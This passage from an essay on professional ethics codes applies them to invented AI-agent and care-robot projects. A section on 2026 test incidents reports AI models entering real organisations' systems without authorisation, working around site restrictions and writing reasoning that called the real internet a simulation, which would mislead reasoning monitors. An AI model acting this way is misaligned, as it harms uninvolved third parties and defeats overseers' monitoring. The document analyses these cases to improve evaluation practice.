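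Unlike the members of BigScience, most of the people these principles concern did not help write them. PRISM, an organisation that works on machine consciousness, adopted them in full in its own *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, and Taipei Times (2025) reported that more than 100 people, including the actor Stephen Fry, had backed them in an open letter. In *Suffering is Real. AI Consciousness is Not*, McNeill and Tucker (2025) pointed out that Conscium, a company that researches AI consciousness, hosted the letter. Conscium also funded Butlin's work on the paper, and Lappas holds a post there. The company has an obvious interest in principles that let such research continue, although they would also restrict its advertising.

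### How the statements compare with professional codes

One argument for team statements is that a small group can name what it will refuse to do, which is plainly true of IIIM and BRL. Another is that people are more likely to keep promises they helped to write. This fits IIIM in 2015 and the Hugging Face team, but only partly BigScience, and hardly at all an organisation that adopts Butlin and Lappas's principles. This argument also weakens over time, as people who had no say in the text replace those who wrote it.

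| Statement | Refusals | Individual conscience | Competence | Complaints and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIIM | Military work and funding; projects meant to harm people or violate rights | No provision for dissent | None | None |
| Bristol Robotics Laboratory | Work whose purpose is to harm people | Members choose their work and suffer no disadvantage | None | Board monitors work; no complaint procedure |
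| *No Justice, No Robots* | Research with or for the police | Each person decides whether to sign | None | None |
| BigScience charter | None; the licence restricts users | Right to object to a value | None | Accountability in principle; no procedure |
| Hugging Face charter | A list of misuses to prevent | No provision for dissent | Self-criticism; no overclaiming | Outsiders can contact the team |
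| Butlin and Lappas | Building conscious AI for other purposes or without safeguards | No provision for dissent | Outside experts; no overconfident claims | Suggested audits and directors with a monitoring role |

Unlike the research teams' statements, the professional codes set out detailed duties on competence, and BCS can expel members. But the codes do not list forbidden projects, as the teams' statements do. A team may see less need for a competence duty because it has already chosen its members, though a laboratory can still gradually take on work that nobody there understands.

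BRL promises that members will not suffer for their choices. No professional body could guarantee this, because a professional body does not assign anyone's work. But BRL does not explain what a member should do if the laboratory breaks the promise.

Butlin and Lappas give the most thought to enforcement. They suggest outside audits, employee assessments that take responsibility into account, and non-executive directors tasked with keeping an organisation to its principles. They admit that these measures may fail when incentives are strong, and expect legislation to become necessary. PRISM's *Confronting a Future with Conscious Machines* reports that one participant at a PRISM event also asked for more about accountability.

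### Pledges by companies

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. As quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Robotics industry takes a stand*, they promised not to "weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that controls them, and not to support others in doing so. They also said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and explore technical features that might reduce the risk.

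Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, welcomed the letter but noted that the signatories could still build other kinds of robot for armies or sell the same robots for surveillance. Hyundai Rotem, a subsidiary of Boston Dynamics' owner Hyundai, was developing a legged military robot with unmanned weapons. It had also based a separate military robot on Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot.

Open Robotics distributes widely used robot software under licences so permissive that, as it explained in Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022), keeping the software out of weapons is "difficult, if not impossible". It could therefore promise only to withhold its own expertise and labour.

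Unitree's robots have since appeared with weapons. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of a wheeled four-legged Unitree robot took part in joint military drills a few weeks before the company unveiled the model. El Español's *La china Unitree aprovecha un proyecto militar de EEUU para diseñar perros* (2026) also describes Chinese military exercises with armed robot dogs. An army can buy a robot and mount a gun on it without the manufacturer's help, so these reports do not prove that Unitree broke its promise. But Unitree's promised review of customers' intentions was meant to prevent this, and the pledge gave outsiders no way to check whether the company carried it out.

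In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles with a list of applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the whole list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values to support national security.

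Two months later IIIM updated its own policy and kept every refusal, though its board could have dropped them as easily as Google's management dropped its own. The two organisations probably chose differently more because of what each stood to gain from defence contracts than because of how each had worded its promise.

### Defence research at British universities

Most university researchers have no team statement. *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues, 2022), published in September 2022 by the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, studied 13 British universities with links to the Ministry of Defence and arms companies. It reported that none of them mentioned autonomous weapons or military research in their research ethics policies, at either university or department level. The campaign sent more than 15 freedom of information requests and did not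 receive a full answer to any of them.

The campaign also identified 65 projects that it thought might contribute to autonomous weapons, and rated 17 of them as higher risk. These numbers warrant more caution than the finding about ethics policies because Griffiths and colleagues assigned the ratings from public information, which was often scarce. One higher-risk project developed software for robot swarms and gave disaster response as its application. The campaign was concerned because armies could also use swarms and one of the partners was Thales, a defence company. As the campaign acknowledges, the ratings therefore reflect possible uses of the research, not the researchers' intentions. The 13 institutions also do not represent British universities in general, since the campaign chose them for their defence links.

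Several universities rejected the accusation. Cambridge protested "in the strongest terms" and pointed to humanitarian uses of its work on swarms. Southampton replied that it had always refused to design or develop weapons. The campaign answered that such refusals mean little without controls on what partners and buyers do later. Edinburgh was more receptive. After pressure from its student council, it intended to write a university-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

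The campaign accused the University of Bristol of inconsistency because BRL studied robot ethics while also doing research that might end up in weapons. BRL's principles allow both, since they exclude only work intended to harm. University College London was in a similar position. It was the only one of the 13 that had signed an international pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, yet the campaign found at least two projects with defence bodies there that might have implications for such weapons.

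Researchers give several reasons for accepting defence money. A Cambridge roboticist told the campaign that they did not actively support autonomous weapons but would consider working with organisations linked to them to keep their research going. The campaign took this as evidence that universities need policies so that nobody has to choose between their ethics and their research. But a policy like IIIM's would not have helped this roboticist, who would still have lost the funding.

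Others point out that military funding often produces civilian technology. Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, found that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations that the US military helped fund. The example supports the argument, since many of those robots do civilian work, but it also shows that a funder cannot control who benefits.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has done research for the US Army, argues, more ambitiously, that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers do, and that research toward this goal could save civilian lives. Whether machines can tell civilians from combatants reliably enough is an open question. Even if they could, BRL's non-lethality principle would probably exclude building such a robot, because it would still be a weapon.

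## Applying the duties to an AI project

Suppose a small software company builds an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools, for a housing association with 6,000 homes. The project is invented, but its problems are common. The agent reads a tenant's repair request, looks up the tenancy, books a contractor and orders parts from suppliers' websites. The company tests the agent on past requests and publishes the results in a paper. The project lead belongs to both BCS and ACM. Nobody else on the team has joined a professional body, so BCS and ACM could discipline only the lead.

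The table shows one way to turn the codes' duties into tasks. Clause numbers with a letter, such as 2a, are from the BCS code, and those with a decimal point are from ACM's. Neither body requires these records or signatures, but without them a member facing a complaint would struggle to show that they had taken care.

| Stage | Duty | Task | Record | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Care over machine-learning risks (2.5); regard for third parties (1b) | List the people the agent could harm and the results that would make the team stop | Risk list with review dates | Project lead |
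| Data | Privacy (1.6, 1a) | Obtain tenants' consent, remove names, set a deletion date | Inventory of the data and of everyone who receives it | Housing association's data protection officer |
| Building | Responsibility for one's work (3c) | Read and test code that an AI wrote | Review note for each change | Engineer who accepts the change |
| Test design | Authorised access (2.8) | Decide which systems the agent may reach, and check that it cannot reach others | List of permitted systems; result of the connection check | Evaluation lead and the host of the test environment |
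| Evaluation | Competence (2a, 2.6) | Run a supervised trial; tell the client about gaps in experience | Trial log; letter to the client | Evaluation lead |
| Review | Honest criticism (2e, 2.4) | Give an outsider the agent and its logs | The outsider's comments and the team's replies | Outside reviewer |
| Publication | Honesty about limitations (1.3, 3e) | Report failures as well as successes | Results of every run, including abandoned ones | All authors |
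| Any incident | Prompt notice (2.9) | Tell the people and organisations affected | Dates of the event, its discovery and the notice | Project lead |

### Tenants' data

The housing association's old repair requests contain names, addresses and sometimes details of an illness or a violent former partner. Tenants gave this information to get repairs done. Under principle 1.6 of the ACM code, the team should get the tenants' consent before using it for another purpose, and should use no more of it than necessary. The team writes to tenants, uses only the requests of those who agree, and replaces the names and addresses in them.

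This protects tenants but weakens the test. People with the most sensitive circumstances are probably the least likely to agree, so the team will not learn how well the agent handles their requests. The team can write fictional requests to cover these cases, and should say so in the paper.

The agent also sends each request to the company that hosts the language model. Tenants may not expect this, so the inventory needs to list that company and what its contract allows it to keep.

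The test logs are harder to deal with because they contain personal data too. Deleting them early protects tenants, but then the team could not investigate a fault discovered later. A reasonable compromise is to remove names from the logs, limit access to two people and delete everything after a year.

### Supervising code that an AI writes

The company's engineers use a coding agent to write most of the software that connects the model to its tools. Clause 3c of the BCS code makes members responsible for their own work and the work of colleagues they supervise. A coding agent is not a colleague, so the most sensible reading is that its code counts as the work of the member who accepts it.

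Developers often give coding agents standing instructions in files stored with a project's code. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 public code repositories on GitHub. They used two language models to compare the files with the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand. Ethics-related statements appeared in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the repositories. Accountability was the most common subject, appearing in 20.6% of files, while the wellbeing of people, society and the environment appeared in only 0.6%.

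The researchers then analysed 702 samples more closely. Of these, 57% named developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, and only 20% named end users or society. None of the 93 files they analysed for fairness dealt with discrimination, and most covered translation and access for disabled people.

The 39.4% figure may include files whose developers were not thinking about ethics. An instruction to keep passwords out of published code counts because it matches the principle on privacy and security, but a developer could write it purely as good engineering. The narrow focus on developers is also partly to be expected, because the files explain how to work on a repository. Gao and colleagues acknowledge both points. They did not test whether agents follow the instructions.

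Their results on supervision are more useful to the invented team. Of 95 files they analysed for accountability, 57 required a person to approve something before the agent proceeded, but only 15 required a person to review what it had produced. An engineer may let the coding agent edit the booking tool without reading the edit, so the team's review note should record what the engineer read and which tests they ran. The engineer should also check the tests, since one file in the study forbade the agent to "delete or weaken tests just to make them pass".

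In six of 15 files about crediting AI for its contributions, developers told the agent to leave out or remove the credit. This makes supervision harder. If the invented company did it, the lead could not tell which changes needed closer reading.

Gao and colleagues recommend backing up written instructions to a coding agent with settings that block particular actions, such as reading a file of passwords. These settings are more dependable than instructions, but they cannot replace the engineer's review. Instructions also cannot replace a code of conduct. If the agent does not follow them and the booking tool sends one tenant's details to another, the engineer who accepted the agent's code is still responsible.

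### Whether to test on live websites

The agent will eventually order parts from real suppliers, and the team has to decide whether to test it on the suppliers' websites. ACM's *Proactive CARE for Computing Professionals* (2021) provides questions for such decisions in four steps: consider, analyse, review and evaluate.

Under **Consider**, the team asks who might be affected, who can act, whose expertise is missing and what the alternatives are. Suppliers might ship parts that nobody wants, and tenants' addresses might end up on order forms. The housing association's repairs staff know which orders are hard to cancel, so the team needs their advice. The team could use the live websites, build copies, or let the agent read the live websites without submitting anything.

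The **Analyse** step covers the rights, obligations, technical facts and parts of the code that bear on each alternative. Principle 2.8 of the ACM code is the most relevant to live testing. It requires professionals to have a reasonable belief that their access is authorised, or a compelling belief that it serves the public good. A system being open to the public does not establish authorisation. For example, a supplier that invites customers to order taps has not agreed to receive hundreds of test orders. The read-only option depends on whether the team's software actually prevents the agent from submitting a form.

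In the **Review** step, the team checks other policies and limits, plans how to reduce unavoidable harm, and looks for further alternatives. The suppliers' terms of use might forbid automated orders, so somebody suggests asking one supplier for a test account. ACM tells users to take any new alternative back through the first two steps. When the team does this, it sees that the supplier's warehouse staff would need a way to recognise test orders.

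In the **Evaluate** step, the team decides which alternative is fairest, identifies the trade-offs, and plans how to tell the people affected and how to judge the decision later. The team chooses copies of the websites for the main test and the supplier's test account for a final check. The copies will lack some oddities of the real websites, so the results may be too optimistic. The lead plans to compare the test results with the agent's first three months of real orders.

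The procedure has no rule for weighing the answers, so a team that had already decided on live testing could answer every question and go ahead. It covers informing suppliers and tenants of the decision, but not asking them what they think. It is probably most useful before anyone has built the connection to the live websites, when changing course is still easy.

### When models under test entered outside systems

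In 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had entered other people's systems during tests. On 21 July OpenAI reported that its models had left an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. It called this a "significant security incident", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The tests used fictional targets, and the models were told in writing that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company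 that built the test environment. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access.

The three outside organisations in Anthropic's July report were third parties in the BCS sense, since the work affected them without their knowledge. None had agreed to take part in a test. Under ACM's principle 2.8, someone who starts an automated program is presumably responsible for the systems it enters. But Anthropic's staff believed the environment was closed, so whether they met their duties depends mainly on whether they had taken enough care to justify that belief.

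They probably had not. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the tests live or reviewing the records more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The tests were meant to measure how well a model could break into computers, and ACM's "extraordinary care" seems appropriate for exactly that kind of work. The misunderstanding with Irregular is also a reason for the invented team to have both the evaluation lead and the host of the test environment sign the connection check.

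Principle 2.9 of the ACM code calls for timely and clear notice to those affected by a data breach. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day and identified the three incidents the next day. It sent notice to the organisations the following Monday, but had not yet reached one of them when it published its report. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, OpenAI took about a week after the escape to realise that its own test was responsible. By then the affected organisation had contacted the FBI.

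Anthropic gave notice soon after it found the incidents, but the earliest of the three had happened in April. A developer cannot warn anyone about an event it has not detected, so the duty to give prompt notice is of little use without monitoring.

A less serious case of the same problem occurred on 18 July, when a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

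Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which followed on 9 October, describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data, in some cases on US government websites. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI had disclosed unexpected interactions between its models and government websites, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

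Giving notice may now be a legal duty as well as a professional one. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the breaches led the White House to require reporting.

The codes apply to the people who designed and ran these tests, whatever the models did. In one of the July incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in its written reasoning. It continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise, given that the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. A human tester who reasoned this way would fail ACM's test for authorisation. In another incident, an internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Neither organisation had agreed to the access, so Anthropic's staff owed both the same care and notice.

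Once developers know from a model's behaviour that it may continue against a real target, ACM's principle 2.5 requires them to reduce that risk before they run the test again.

Anthropic's July account names no engineers. It follows what the company calls a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for faults in a process rather than for someone to punish. Professional codes, by contrast, assign duties to individuals. The two approaches can coexist if signatures mainly establish who has to check what. But if a professional body punished every engineer who admitted a misconfiguration, engineers would soon report fewer of them.

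### Competence to run the evaluation

The fictional company's evaluation lead has tested ordinary software for years but has never tested an agent. Under ACM's code, a member in this position should tell the client about this gap in experience. The BCS note on first-of-kind projects suggests having someone with relevant experience review the plan.

Experience alone does not make an evaluator competent. Anthropic had run cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025 and still failed to notice the open connection. A record of what the evaluator checked is better evidence of competence than a list of earlier jobs.

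Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should verify before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access, and have the model try to escape from it under close supervision. They should confirm that each task can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside its limits. They should state those limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. During the test, a monitor should alert a person and stop any run that exceeds the limits.

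Booking repairs is much less dangerous than attacking computers, but most of these practices also suit the invented project. For example, a past request might need a boiler part that the manufacturer has since discontinued. The evaluation lead should remove that request or tell the agent to report that the part is unavailable. Otherwise, the agent might search for the part on websites the team never meant it to visit.

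A monitor also needs a record of what the agent did. In a later assessment, Anthropic tested monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the case Anthropic considered most worrying, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. The invented team's monitor should therefore check which websites the agent contacted and which forms it submitted, whatever explanation the agent wrote.

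### Outside criticism and honest results

Suppose the agent completes 352 of 400 test requests, or 88%. The team gives an outside reviewer the agent and its logs. The reviewer finds that engineers used 100 of the requests while adjusting the agent's instructions, and that the agent completed 97 of those. It completed 255 of the other 300, or 85%. The team should publish the lower figure and explain the correction.

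Even the 85% completion rate doesn't show how the agent fails, which matters most to a housing association. In 36 of the 45 remaining failures, the agent asked a person for help. In the other nine it did the wrong thing, including twice filing a report of a gas smell as routine. A paper that gave only the completion rate would be accurate but misleading. Principle 1.3 of the ACM code calls for full disclosure of a system's limitations to the appropriate parties, which here include anyone considering using the agent.

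The housing association might not want the gas reports disclosed. If the contract bound the project lead to confidentiality, the exception in clause 3e of the BCS code could excuse the lead for withholding them. The lead should therefore make sure the original contract includes a right to publish failures, because the association may be less willing to agree once it knows how embarrassing they are.

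Anthropic's incidents provide an example of outside criticism. The company signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers received the same access to internal systems as employees. Few reviewers of research papers get comparable access. As Anthropic described it on 9 September, the agreement covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can extend it.

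METR runs its own evaluations, so it also had to check whether agents had hacked third parties during them. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of this.

In August, while gathering records for METR to review, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. The invented team might also find runs that everyone had forgotten while organizing its logs for a reviewer.

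Anthropic also had to correct its own explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. It was somewhat encouraged that the research model had stopped on its own, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, and that their behaviour was reckless. When its researchers reran the research model from points in the original record, the model usually continued the attack, so the earlier stop may have been luck. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

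A single run is weak evidence of how an agent will behave, so the hypothetical team should repeat each request several times and report how often the result changes. It should also publish corrections.

Anthropic said its July analysis was limited partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Rushing can make an explanation less accurate, but a team can give notice first and explain later. If the repair agent sends a tenant's address to the wrong supplier, the project lead can tell the tenant that day what the agent sent and to whom. Finding out why may take weeks, so the lead should say in the first message that the team does not yet know.

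## Applying the duties to a robotics project

A robot can hurt people directly, including people who never agreed to be near it, whereas most of the repair agent's mistakes would affect tenants through another person, such as a plumber who arrives at the wrong flat. Suppose a university laboratory and a small company build a wheeled robot with one arm for a care home with 40 residents. It fetches drinks, reminds residents to take their medicine, calls staff when someone falls, and makes conversation. The project's lead engineer belongs to BCS, ACM and IEEE.

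### What changes when the system has a body

Factories usually keep robots in cages to protect workers, but a care robot has to work beside people. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, therefore expect care robots to have more accidents per machine. The users may be frail and have no training, and their rooms change constantly, whereas a factory arranges its floor to suit the robot. The range of possible harms is also wider, because a user may come to believe the robot cares for them.

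The prediction is plausible, but accident data were scarce even for industry. A Finnish study that Winfield and colleagues cite analysed 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. About 20% happened while the machine was running undisturbed, and many happened while someone was dealing with a fault. In a care home, that person might be a carer freeing a blocked wheel, so the team needs to test how the robot behaves during faults as well as in its normal routine.

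The home's manager and many residents can agree to a trial. If a resident with dementia cannot consent, English law normally requires researchers to consult someone close to the resident. Nobody will have asked for consent from the grandson who visits on Sunday or the agency nurse who covers one night. Both are third parties under the BCS code, so the lead must have due regard for their legitimate rights.

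A robot also carries its camera from room to room, and may enter a bedroom while a carer is washing someone. *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (Riek and Howard, 2014) suggests switching off video during intimate procedures. It also recommends protocols for touching people, which human carers already learn in training.

Some residents may mistake the machine for a companion. *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019), a white paper from the British robotics research network UK-RAS, warns that it is fairly easy to make a robot behave as if it has feelings, and that vulnerable users may come to depend on it. It says general engineering ethics is probably adequate for simple robots, but not for machines that take over human decisions, such as whether a resident on the floor needs help.

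### An ethical risk assessment for the care home

BS 8611 is a British standard for identifying and reducing the ethical risks of robots. It guides designers, managers, operators and others, and builds on separate safety standards. The current edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), replaced BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) in March 2023. BSI updated one table and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks.

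*RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) explains the terms used in the 2016 edition. Ethical harm is anything likely to damage people's mental wellbeing, society or the environment, and a hazard is anything that could cause such harm. Risk is the probability that the harm will occur, given how often and how severely the hazard affects people. The edition listed 20 hazards and risks, including deception, addiction and loss of employment.

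Winfield and Winkle applied the method to an imaginary robot teddy bear. They rated each hazard's likelihood as high, medium or low and proposed a mitigation. They gave the same medium rating to the battery catching fire and to someone tripping over the toy, so the care-home team rates severity separately. The team also records who is exposed to each hazard, how to verify the mitigation, and which professional duty applies.

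| Hazard | Who bears it | Likelihood; severity | Mitigation | Verification | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot knocks someone over | Residents with walking frames, visitors, staff | Medium; high | Low speed, audible movement, a stop button within reach | Measure stopping distance with a dummy and a walking frame before residents take part | IEEE I.1; BCS 1a |
| Camera films someone undressed | Residents, carers | High; high | Shutter that closes at bedroom doors; no stored images | Outsider inspects files and network traffic after a staged washing routine | ACM 1.6; BCS 1a, 1b |
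| Resident takes the robot for a friend | Residents, especially those with dementia | High; medium | No speech that claims feelings; staff explain that it is a machine | Psychologist reviews conversations and interviews residents and relatives | ACM 1.3 |
| Staff rely on a fall alarm that fails | Residents, especially at night | Medium; high | Keep night rounds and existing alarms; alert staff if the connection drops | Stage falls with the network on and off; count night rounds before and during the trial | ACM 2.5; BCS 3e |
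| Robot leaves when the funding ends | Residents attached to it | High; medium | Announce the end date at the start; arrange extra visits afterwards | Interview residents before and after the robot leaves | ACM 3.6; BCS 1a |

An engineer cannot build directly from the duties in the last column. IEEE's I.1 contains no speed limit, for example, so the team has to work one out. Suppose the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and slows by 0.5 metres per second every second. It travels 15 centimetres before braking and 25 while braking, for a total of 40. At half the speed, it stops within about 14 centimetres. Harder braking would also shorten the distance but might spill hot tea on someone.

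Suppose the robot's fall alarm detects all 60 falls that volunteers stage on mats. When a test produces no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so the alarm could miss up to about 5% of such falls, or one in 20. Residents may also fall in ways the test did not cover, such as behind furniture or by sliding slowly from a chair. Under clause 3e of the BCS code, the lead must not let the home believe that the alarm can replace night rounds.

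The camera shutter protects residents' privacy but makes the alarm less useful in bedrooms, where a fall may go unnoticed for hours. A sensor that measures distance without taking pictures might help, though it could miss falls that a camera would catch. Residents who understand the choice should probably make it themselves.

An assessment can also lead a team to remove a function. The team drops the company's plan to let relatives watch and speak through the robot, because a resident could not easily tell when a relative was listening and other residents would appear on camera. Winfield and Winkle similarly recommended removing their teddy bear's child-minder function because parents might rely on it too much.

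Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that such assessments are subjective and may miss risks. There are no agreed measures of over-trust, and people from different cultures may react differently to the same robot. They therefore advise teams to involve potential users and psychologists, and to repeat the assessment over the product's life. This takes time, and at least one of the UK-RAS white paper's authors had found that design reviews rarely left enough time for ethical reflection.

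### Principles for people who build robots

In September 2010, the British research councils for engineering and physical sciences and for the arts and humanities held a meeting on robotics, where specialists drafted five principles for people who design, sell and use robots. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the principles with commentary. Boden and colleagues call robots "simply tools" and reject Asimov's laws, partly because those laws treat robots as if they were people.

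The first principle is not to design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, "except in the interests of national security". Bristol Robotics Laboratory's ban on lethal work has no such exception. Under the other principles, people remain responsible for robots and must comply with the law, including privacy law. They should also make robots safe and secure, avoid deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users, and make it possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

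The commentary discusses a care robot that collects information about a vulnerable person day and night and sends it to a hospital. Designers have to weigh the medical benefit against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment. The commentary recommends keeping data only for a limited time and suggests off-switches as one way to respect such rules.

The group found the principle on deception the hardest to word. It allows a robot to give an impression of intelligence, provided that people can find out what it really is. The care-home robot may therefore have a friendly voice, but it must not tell a lonely resident that it will be sad unless the family renews a subscription. Being able to find out the truth gives little protection to someone with dementia, who may learn that the robot is a machine and forget within hours.

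Boden and colleagues suggest identifying the person responsible for a robot through a register like the one for cars, or a searchable online licence for each robot. The care-home team could start by labelling the robot with a name and telephone number.

Riek and Howard's proposed code has a "prime directive" of respect for human persons and 15 more specific principles. Under these, practitioners should respect people's emotional needs, provide an obvious way to stop the robot, and consider people's tendency to become attached to it. Riek and Howard also recommend deciding in advance how to look after people when a research project ends and the robot goes away. The table lists the robot's departure as a hazard because losing the robot could leave someone worse off than before the project.

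Five of the 15 principles depend on "reasonable design objectives". Privacy, for instance, deserves respect "to the greatest extent consistent with" those objectives. A company whose objective was constant monitoring could argue that a camera shutter was inconsistent with it. The word "reasonable" limits this argument, but Riek and Howard do not say who decides what is reasonable. They wanted professional associations to endorse a code for the field. Without that backing, no committee can discipline a roboticist for ignoring their code.

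The proposed code also restricts a common research technique called Wizard of Oz, in which a hidden person operates the robot. In an early trial, the care-home team might have an engineer type the robot's replies. A resident who believes they are talking to a machine could then reveal something they would never tell a stranger. Riek and Howard ask researchers to consider what to disclose and when, whether people can opt out, and what happens if the connection to the operator fails.

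IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines measurable levels for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. A resident might need a simple spoken account of what the robot is doing, while an investigator needs detailed records. The team can choose a level for each group and test whether the robot meets it, which is easier than testing a general duty of honesty. RoboTIPS, a British research project on responsible robotics, lists Alan Winfield of Bristol Robotics Laboratory as the standard's first author in its *publications and useful links*. Winfield also helped write the principles of robotics.

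### The ethical black box

RoboTIPS has developed a robot equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for it. The recorder stores what the robot sensed, what its control system told the motors to do, how they actually moved and, ideally, the reasons for each decision. Every record has a date and time, and new records overwrite the oldest when the memory is full. The recorder must also contain the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot.

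Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues also want the records to help a robot explain its actions to users, but they concede that a robot reading its own recorder would break the rule of one-way flow.

The draft requires each record of the robot's operation to include a time and some fields for checking that the record is intact, but it makes most of the useful data optional, including motor positions, sensor readings and decisions. This flexibility suits robots with different parts, but a recorder that stores almost nothing could comply. The care-home team should therefore write its own list of data that the robot must record.

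Recording too much creates a different problem, the loss of residents' privacy. If the recorder saved a photograph with every record, one per second, it would produce a film of their daily lives. Storage is a weaker reason to leave photographs out. A day's 86,400 records, at 400 bytes each, take up about 35 megabytes. Adding a 50-kilobyte photograph to each would bring the total to around 4.4 gigabytes, which would still fit on a cheap memory card.

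Winfield and colleagues' 2020 paper illustrates an accident investigation with a fictional case. Rose, who lives in a retirement complex, falls while reaching for a high cupboard, and her robot does not call for help. Investigators interview Rose, a neighbour, a paramedic and a cleaner, then read the robot's recorder. They arrange the facts in a graph of causes and test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one.

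The robot did not cause the fall, but its alarm failed. It had lost its connection to the home's sensors, and regular disinfecting had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors. It had reported the connection fault by asking Rose aloud for help, but she probably did not understand the request. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, which would not have worked anyway because it used the same connection. The investigators recommend adding a backup connection and sending fault alerts to an engineer. The invented care home also disinfects equipment, so its team should repeat the fall tests after several weeks of normal cleaning.

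Air accident investigators collect evidence to prevent another accident, and rules limit how that evidence can be used to punish people or support legal claims. Riek and Howard, by contrast, want people to be able to reconstruct a robot's decisions for litigation. The care home should settle who may read the recorder, and why, before the robot trial starts. If carers expect their manager to use the recordings against them, they may switch the robot off or hide near misses.

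### Mock accidents

Winfield (2022) was puzzled that there had been almost no research on investigating robot accidents. RoboTIPS therefore staged some investigations. According to RoboTIPS (2025), five volunteers acted out an accident with a Pepper care robot in July 2022, and two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in it. In June 2023, investigators identified why a toy robot dog had begun to behave differently and distress a girl, and the causes included a software virus. In this second case, the team staged only the investigation, for ethical and practical reasons.

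*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a February 2024 trial with a powered suit that helps a wearer lift loads. Volunteers played the workers, managers and paramedic without a script. Only the volunteer playing the victim knew the full story beforehand. Two other volunteers, who had not seen the accident, inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the recorder.

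In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls. Paul then carries on lifting boxes alone, and one hits him in the face. The investigators found that all the recorder's readings had dropped to zero at the time of Paul's accident and correctly concluded that the suit had lost power. The organisers had disconnected it on purpose.

The investigators were much less confident about the scuffle. The recorder showed no movement of the suit's arms, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. But a fault that day had stopped it from capturing signals from Paul's muscles, so they could not be sure. This unplanned fault is the most useful result of the trial for other teams. A recorder can fail without anyone noticing, so the care-home team should check each morning that every compulsory reading is arriving. The investigators recommended an alarm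 for failed muscle sensors and a design that would not freeze under load during a power failure.

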